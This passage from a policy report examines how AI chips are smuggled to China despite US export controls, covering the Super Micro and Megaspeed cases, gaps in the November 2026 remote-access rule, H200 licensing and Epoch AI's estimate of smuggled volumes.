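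Officials did not always see the goods they were checking. They rated 82% of the checks favourable, which was supposed to mean that the item was in the stated place and being used as stated. In 62 cases, more than one in six of the favourable results, they gave that rating without seeing the item. When agents visited a Russian importer of thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were out with sales staff, and the agents took the company's word for the rest. About a quarter of the visits were to an importer's office instead of the company using the goods.

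The agents often lacked the knowledge to judge what they saw. More than three-quarters of the 26 who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields, which together accounted for 89% of the checks. China also limited how many checks Commerce could make each year. After a bad result, Commerce put the company on a watch list that other exporters could not see, but the company could still get a licence. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started from one of these checks.

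Commerce objected that GAO expected the checks to do more than they were meant to. GAO answered that Commerce, in its own guidance, called them the first line of defence once goods had left the country. Commerce had also shown it could carry out better checks. In February 2003, government engineers spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools, then examined them in China and found that the company had kept to its licence. But Commerce could hardly prepare like this for thousands of licences.

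### How a check works now

An inspector visits the site, asks to see the whole shipment, compares it with the records and asks how the buyer is using it. When GAO studied the system, special agents based in the United States did most of these inspections, and officials at American embassies did the rest. The agents could make arrests in the United States but had no power to investigate abroad, so they depended on the buyer's cooperation and often on the host government's.

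That dependence remains. In June 2025, Singaporean law enforcement officers accompanied BIS agents on an inspection of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to Business Today. Sellers also inspect their customers. Nvidia says it carries out its own post-shipment verifications (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026).

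The records available to inspectors have changed more than the site visits have. A licence application names the user and the purpose, which an inspector can check against the site. When there is no licence, as with many AI chips sent to Southeast Asia, the inspector has to rely on the seller's and buyer's records of the sale. MeriTalk reports that the rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

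### What a seller can notice

A seller normally screens a buyer by comparing its name, owners and address with government blacklists, then asking what the chips are for. For a large order, the seller should also check whether the buyer has the money, the staff and a building with enough power. If the answers are inconsistent, the seller should hold the order until somebody explains why.

A Texas case shows how many warning signs a chip sale may carry. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The company had been inactive for ten years when it began ordering chips in October 2024, and it worked from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025). It then bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. More than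 $50 million of its funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China, according to the US attorney in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

A blacklist search might not have stopped Hsu, because his company was American and had no record of smuggling. Visiting the office, or asking how a dormant firm could afford such an order, would have been more useful. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, and GAO's undercover buyers had signed similar promises in 2009. He benefited from the gap they had exposed, because he bought the chips inside the United States and broke the law only when he exported them.

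Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of one man's chips reached China, and that authorities stopped about $100 million more from leaving. In a related case, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse relabel Nvidia chips with a made-up brand name. Investigators seized over $30 million worth of hardware the next day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that straw purchasers obtained the chips by naming false customers. If so, the sellers collected the customers' names, as they should, but did not find out whether they were real.

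### The Super Micro case

Hsu deceived his supplier from outside, but in the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the seller's own senior staff took part in the deception. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the accusation against Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

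According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often give as the amount diverted. The Department of Justice gives a figure only for the servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years.

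As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers. The table compares the assumption behind each safeguard with what prosecutors say happened.

| Safeguard | What it took for granted | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|
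| Approval of orders | The buyer's documents were true | False records named Company-1 as the end user |
| Holds on shipments | Managers would leave the holds in place | Liaw and Chang took steps to remove them |
| Proof of data centre space | The leases were genuine | Chang helped to produce false leases |
| Company audit, August 2025 | The auditor was independent, and boxes with the right labels held real servers | Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, who saw dummies |
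| Commerce inspection, December 2025 | Boxes with the right labels held real servers | Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies |

All four of the company's own safeguards relied on the honesty of people who wanted the sales to go through. If the allegations are true, two sales managers had enough influence to disable all four. Another form for Company-1 to complete would have made little difference. A hold that only someone outside the sales department could lift would have helped, as would a call to the landlord named on the leases.

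The Commerce inspection did not depend on Super Micro's managers, but like the August audit, it relied on the assumption that the boxes held real servers. Switching on randomly chosen servers would have tested that assumption. The Department of Justice describes the dummies as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim that it succeeded. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the indictment followed within about three months.

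Even a perfect inspection in December would have come too late to keep those servers out of China. It could only have led to arrests and stopped later orders. No later safeguard on the list acted before the goods left, so the seller's approval was close to a single point of failure for preventing diversion.

### Allegation, plea and verdict

Only Sun has pleaded guilty, which he did on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The March indictment charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun admitted those and a fourth, to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).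 His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court had set his trial for 2 November, but in mid-November Mint still described the allegations as not established in court. Chang has not appeared before the court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

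Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the accused men had deceived the company too, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

### Megaspeed as an inventory test

In the other large case, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while an on-site count reportedly catalogued about 86,000. About 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, were therefore not catalogued. The import figure is at least consistent with Bloomberg's estimate, repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* (2026), that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Dividing that value by the number of chips imported gives about $34,000 a chip, or $270,000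 for an eight-chip server.

A gap this large needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that 50,000 chips went to China. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody counted. Bloomberg's total runs from Megaspeed's founding in 2023 to November 2025, so a count made earlier in 2025 would also have missed the latest deliveries.

Where an inspection takes place matters even more. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Megaspeed's Nvidia chips never entered Singapore and went to other countries. If the joint inspection of June 2025 covered only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, inspectors could have examined records and questioned executives but not counted chips. The inspection would then have had the same weakness as the visits to importers' offices that GAO criticised in 2004.

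Inspectors could check whether many chips are missing without counting them all. They could pick serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales records and ask Megaspeed to show them those chips at short notice. If 37% were missing, a sample of ten would have about a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.63¹⁰). The serial numbers have to come from the seller, because a sample from the buyer's stock can include only chips that are still there.

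### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The Commerce and Justice Departments published a chronology of the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. The last entry in this table comes from Commerce's later decision.

| Date | Official action |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring systems identify possible diversion |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
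| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 17 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement, which announces no charges |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist |

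Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singaporean authorities did not find enough evidence to charge the executive they questioned. They are still investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases and whether servers shipped to Malaysia later went elsewhere. Apex Enterprise Solutions, another listed company, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake. A listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* (2026) points out.

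Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the company was added to the Entity List, which requires every seller to have a licence to supply it with American goods. Nvidia's own list bound only Nvidia, and a reseller that checked only the government's list during those months would not have found Megaspeed there. GAO described much the same problem in 2004, when exporters could not see Commerce's watch list.

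Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and Commerce left out a designation that extends the blacklist to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026) counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would need a licence for those even without the listing, but BIS will now presume against granting one. If so, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

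### Enforcement capacity and the will to use it

The 428 checks that GAO reviewed average about 143 a year across all dual-use goods in the countries of concern. The random inspections that CNAS proposed in 2023 would require about 460 a year for AI chips alone. GAO identified 35 active special agents who had taken part in trips to carry out such checks, and most of them did this in addition to investigations at home.

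More officers would not remove the need for foreign help. Wong said that "we do not enforce America's export controls", although he doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. Singapore's government can investigate false declarations under its own law, but if the servers are in Malaysia, its police would need Malaysia's help to count them.

The joint statement cited charges against 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration as evidence of vigorous enforcement, and Commerce claimed that penalties in export control cases had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. Critics focused on the delay in restricting Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote that Commerce had put off the restrictions despite repeated warnings, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why the listing had taken so long. Treasury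 Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained publicly that the company was not on the list.

The two sides are measuring different things. The US attorney in Houston said Hsu's conviction was the first of its kind, so seventeen defendants is a real increase in the personal risk of smuggling. But the number of charges doesn't show what share of schemes investigators found, and one large settlement can multiply the penalty total. The critics have the stronger case on speed. Commerce had grounds to investigate in 2024 and to inspect in June 2025, and it did not need a criminal conviction to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

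A shortage of inspectors cannot fully explain the delay either. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Many sellers and inspectors consult that list, so a political decision to stop updating it weakens all their checks at once. They must still look into a buyer's ownership, but they get no warning about a company that hides its owners well.

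### The seller as gatekeeper

Governments rely on sellers because sellers know the most. A server maker knows how quickly a customer's orders are growing, which machines it has shipped and where it has sent engineers to install them. BIS may see none of this unless it asks, as it did with Nvidia in May 2025. A seller can also refuse an order the same day, without proving anything in court.

The seller also loses money each time it refuses a customer. The alleged front company accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A compliance officer who questioned that customer put that revenue at risk, and allegedly had to do so against the wishes of a co-founder who sat on the board. The seller also pays the people who check its sales, much as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their own auditors.

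Nvidia's record with Megaspeed supports both views of sellers. Nvidia cut off the customer long before the government did, but only around the time investigators asked for its sales records. Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage. Nvidia has since formed an export control committee and said it would hire three compliance and security officers who report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It will also require some data centres abroad to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. Having the new officers report to the chief executive should make it harder for a sales manager to overrule them, but it won't protect them if the chief executive wants the sale. A duty to report suspicious orders to BIS at the same time as to the chief executive would give them that protection.

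A prosecution in Taiwan involves the same conflict inside Nvidia, and a government check that caught what the sellers missed. Prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over 130 Super Micro servers, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. They say Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to inspect the buyer's rented data centre space in September 2025. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch allegedly knew that the space was too small for the order and that the "lease" was only a price quotation, but let Nvidia's inspectors believe nothing was wrong. He also allegedly pressed for faster approval before the review was complete. The data centre's project manager, also a defendant, denies any crime and compares his firm's role to a landlord's.

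The scheme failed when the group tried to ship the last 56 servers to Japan. Taiwanese customs officers, who had no sale to lose, insisted on an export permit, and the false documents in the application exposed the group.

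## Testing the export rules: rented computing, licences and contract chipmakers

Unlike smugglers, a company that finds a lawful route to the same computing power does not have to deceive or bribe anyone. A single definition or licensing decision can open such a route, so a regulator has to test its rules as well as the people who apply them.

### How to test a rule on paper

A paper test starts from an outcome the rule should prevent. The tester looks for a sequence of permitted steps that leads to that outcome, and records the wording that permits each step and the fact that decides whether the wording applies. It helps to have one lawyer argue for the restricted company and another for the regulator. If both accept that every step is lawful, the rule has a gap. If they disagree, companies may use the route for years before anyone settles the question.

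Under the US blacklists, for example, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary until September 2025, when a new rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A second test on paper would be whether a subsidiary 49% owned by listed firms could still buy. Cross (2025) notes in *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* that BIS had anticipated this and told sellers to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign, but such a sign only obliges a seller to look further. The original gap reopened when BIS suspended the rule that November.

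A route that looks lawful to a company can still be illegal. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, began building machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea. It reasoned that this made them foreign products, which it could sell to the Chinese foundry SMIC without a licence. BIS disagreed, because the company had shipped nearly all the parts from the United States and had adopted the process only to avoid needing a licence. In February 2026 the company settled for about $252 million, the legal maximum, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. A paper test should therefore record how the regulator would probably interpret the rules, as well as what they seem to allow.

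### How renting became a way round the controls

BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), used the phrase "for an entity", which left the status of rentals unclear.

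A test on paper would have found the gap by tracing a case in which a Malaysian company buys chips for a local data centre and a Chinese company rents them to train its model over the network. National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, although it suggests that some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally.

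BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have narrowed the gap from 2025 by requiring licences worldwide. Without a licence, each customer could have bought only 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to replace it.

That decision also created doubt about direct sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that such sales needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may already have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* says the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop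 using chips they already had.

The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act, a clearer solution that would extend export control law to cloud computing (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). It has not become law. BIS instead issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

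### The dispute over what the 2023 rule meant

BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a chip is "for an entity" if that entity is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, meaning it uses more than half the computing power. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

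Lawyers have several objections. The 2009 and 2014 advice took the opposite position, and WilmerHale adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive prohibition.

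BIS has a better argument than its critics allow. The old advice covered the rental service, whereas the 2023 rule covered shipping the chips, which is an export under any interpretation. A data centre built for one Chinese client could reasonably count as being "for" that client. But the 2023 wording contains no 50% test, so a company that rented 60% of its capacity to Chinese customers had little chance of knowing that it had broken the rule.

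### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule restricts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case.

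TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. National Law Review gives an H100 a TPP of 15,832, which puts the limit at:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

Restricted companies therefore cross the new limit when together they can use 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, at one site. Data centres count as one site if their networks let them share work as a single unit. The Diffusion Rule's allowance was more than twice as large, but it applied to one customer's purchases in a year.

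Being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable also counts as "knowledge" of it, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

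These duties continue after delivery. A data centre that starts renting above the limit needs BIS's permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the chips will be used, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

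### Testing the new rule

Suppose the goal is to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model on American chips outside China. The table lists some routes the company's lawyers might consider.

| Route | Treatment under the new rule | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rent 5,000 H100s at one foreign site | Needs a licence | The renter's honesty about its ownership |
| Rent 700 H100s at each of ten foreign sites | No licence under the new limit if the sites are not linked | The meaning of "linked" |
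| Pay a foreign firm to train the model | Needs a licence above the limit if the supplier has reason to know | The firm's honesty about its client |
| Rent in the United States | Outside the rule's text | The location of the chips |
| Rent chips to recommend products or content | No licence, but a report to BIS | The operator's account of what the chips are running |

The clearest gap is renting chips in US data centres. National Law Review points out that these chips have never left the country, so the rule does not cover them. The renter would still have to find an American company willing to rent to it, but this rule does not limit how much it could rent.

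Splitting the work among foreign sites is harder to judge. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 757 of them would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU places extra duties on a model. Ten such sites working together would take about 39 days, plus the time lost exchanging data between them. Connecting the sites might also make them "linked", but it is unclear whether this applies when the customer's own software connects clusters owned by unrelated companies. A developer could avoid the question by giving each site a separate job, such as running experiments or producing training data.

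Tang and Tran report that several export control specialists thought the threshold would have to be ten times lower if a developer could split a sensitive job among ten clusters. The lower threshold, about 76 H100s or ten servers, would bring many ordinary researchers and start-ups under scrutiny.

BIS's reading of the 2023 rule closes part of this route. A Chinese company that rented all of a 700-chip data centre would be under the new limit but would be the site's exclusive user. To rent 757 H100s without breaching either restriction, it would need a site with at least 1,514. Large cloud companies could offer that easily.

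The customer checks depend heavily on the renter's statement of who owns it. The renter gives this statement to the data centre, which passes it to the supplier, which keeps it for BIS. If none of these three organisations looks beyond the statement, one convincing lie defeats all three checks, which makes this a common-cause failure. The presumption of knowledge deals with a data centre that refuses to answer, but not with one that passes on a false answer in good faith. Tang and Tran mention recent reports that Chinese-linked customers have hidden their identities behind intermediaries.

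After delivery, often only the data centre operator knows who is using the chips. The monthly reports for the five countries record shipments, so they would not show that a Malaysian site with an American owner had later changed its customers. The rule still prohibits the change, but BIS would need another source to discover it.

Under the 90-day requirement, operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", in the wording Morrison Foerster quotes. This gives an operator that plans to expand good reason to comply. The threat is weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs, unless it also falls under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition operators would break by carrying on without a licence, and doubts whether the law gives the agency power over every part of the rule. A court could more easily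 uphold the controls on new shipments, since regulating exports is BIS's ordinary work. If the court struck down the rest, existing rentals could continue.

### Licensing as a single decision

A licence can allow more access to restricted chips than any ambiguous definition in the rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. BIS changed its licence review policy to match in January 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy.

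Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users, and the exports may not divert foundry capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited companies cannot use the chips remotely. A US laboratory tests each shipment before export.

The laboratory can confirm what the chips are before they leave, but not what happens to them afterwards. To find that out, the US relies largely on the buyers in China, where Tang and Tran expect US officials to have great difficulty checking end uses. The approval is therefore close to a single point of failure, because if BIS approves the wrong buyer, customs officers will find valid papers and let the shipment through.

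BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports these figures, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The 879,000 chips together have more than 1,100 times the computing power at which the new rental rule requires a licence for a single site.

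Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals show how much the government was willing to let China buy, not how much computing power China gained.

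### The case for and against selling H200s

Supporters of the sales want to keep China dependent on American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the policy, warned that the United States will have lost if Huawei's chips are everywhere in five years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). On this view, a ban forces Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for its next design.

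Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion", arguing that China will build its own industry whatever the US sells. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, also thinks that China does not intend to depend on Nvidia, but he expects the decision to have a smaller effect than other critics fear.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, disputed the evidence for the policy. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that he said Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would rely on Chinese factories. If he is right, the controls were working and the government relaxed them because of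 a misleading comparison.

Two Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, made a legal argument based on the 2018 export control law's policy of restricting goods that would significantly help another country's military. They also pointed out that the Justice Department had called the H200 "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

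The argument depends on sales reducing China's effort to replace American chips, but the evidence so far suggests that they do not. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, and has told companies to avoid foreign ones unless strictly necessary. They conclude that the H200 would relieve China's short-term shortage without making it a long-term customer. So few chips have been delivered that neither the military benefit nor China's dependence on American chips can be large yet.

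### Contract chipmakers

A restricted company can also design its own chip and have a foundry outside China make it. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. TSMC needed a licence to supply Huawei with such dies. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it after the discovery. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

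Whoever was responsible, the case exposed a weakness in the rules. A foundry can examine the chip it is making, but it usually has to rely on the designer to say who will use it. The January 2025 foundry rule reduced this reliance by presuming that certain advanced chips were for data centres and so needed a licence. The presumption could be overcome if the designer had approved or authorised status, if the foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and confirmed its transistor count, or if an approved packaging company confirmed the count.

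The number of transistors is a rough guide to a chip's computing power, and a manufacturer can check it without relying on the customer's word. The check has to cover the finished package, because a designer can combine several small dies into one powerful processor. The manufacturer still can't tell from the count who will receive the chip.

In November 2026 BIS removed both counting options for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, the five newly controlled countries or certain others. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status. A foundry also needs a licence to transfer data-centre chips anywhere in the world for a designer that has neither status. The change may also hurt honest designers. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

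On paper, the new rule would stop a Chinese designer from openly ordering the same dies without BIS approval. A front company in an allied country could still try to order them by hiding its Chinese parent and claiming authorised status. The foundry would then need to discover the real owner, as a data centre does when it rents out chips. An approved or authorised designer also overcomes the presumption without a transistor count, so one mistaken approval could remove the only check that does not depend on the customer's identity.

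## Estimating how many chips get through

A weak link matters more when more chips pass through it. A reseller that never checks its customers does little damage if it sells 200 chips a year, while a front company that deceives a careful server maker may obtain 50,000. A regulator with few inspectors therefore needs to know how many chips move along each route as well as how easily each safeguard fails.

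Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so any estimate has to start from the cases that happened to come to light. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, explain why sellers, the US government and outside researchers all have little data. Sellers have a reason to do only the minimum checks, because US law imposes criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China. Outside researchers could trace American chips to Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware, but nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence.

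### How Epoch AI built its estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, but not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. It counts the smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. An older A100 counts as about 0.3, and a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5.

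Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate trade and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of these two points. For the diversion estimate, it collected 12 cases from indictments and news reports. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

Epoch then corrected for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. It assumed that reports are about 80% accurate overall and gave the two largest cases their own ranges. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, because the indictment alleges that most of them did. For Megaspeed, its range ran from none to all of the 50,000 uncatalogued chips.

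The last step was to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch's median assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals.

A rough calculation with middle values shows how these steps combine. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the others come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents:

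191,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 611,000

Epoch's own median estimate, calculated from whole ranges instead of middle values, is about 530,000 chips. At a 25% detection rate, three-quarters of the chips in the total appear in no known case.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, when reporters had found between 70 and 100, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. It assumed that a vendor usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but raised the upper limit to 40,000 for April to July 2025. The US was blocking sales of the H20 in those months, and the Financial Times reported that one seller moved almost $400 million worth of chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors. For example, 75 vendors selling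 1,500 chips each would move 112,500 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 137,000.

Epoch used Monte Carlo simulation to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and the central 90% of results form the interval. Epoch then averaged the draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments provide specific quantities.

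| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | About 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | About 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | About 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the resale figure even though the diversion estimate has more weight. In both estimates, a few very high draws pull the mean above the median, and averaging the draws moves the combined median up towards those means. A total of 660,000 would be roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

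### How much depends on the detection rate

Suppose investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The true total would be 2 million if they detect 10% of smuggling and 250,000 if they detect 80%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate.

Epoch AI gives its 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. In the invented example, a 60% rate would imply about 333,000 chips, so the discrepancy affects the low end of the estimate more than the high end.

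Using a single detection rate also assumes that investigators find large and small schemes equally often, though a company that orders billions of dollars' worth of servers probably leaves more traces than one that orders a few dozen. If investigators find 25% of large schemes, the two largest cases imply about six more of the same size that remain undetected. If they instead find 60% of the volume in large schemes but only 10% in small ones, the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's cases would imply a total of about 720,000, compared with 1.13 million at a uniform 25%. Neither total is corrected for false allegations.

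### Whether the two estimates check each other

Agreement between the diversion and resale estimates is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, but they total only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. A larger overlap may come from the Financial Times report that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of chips in China during the H20 ban, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion. The report repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers, and Epoch cannot tell how many of them are the ones prosecutors later described.

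The resale estimate also takes its vendor numbers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from Grunewald and Fist's study for CNAS. A mistake in that study would affect both estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Averaging the two estimates narrowed the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. If both assume too many Blackwell chips, for instance, averaging will not remove that error. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even that interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, which does not quite fit Epoch's statement that it is almost certainly above 300,000.

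### Comparing chips with chips

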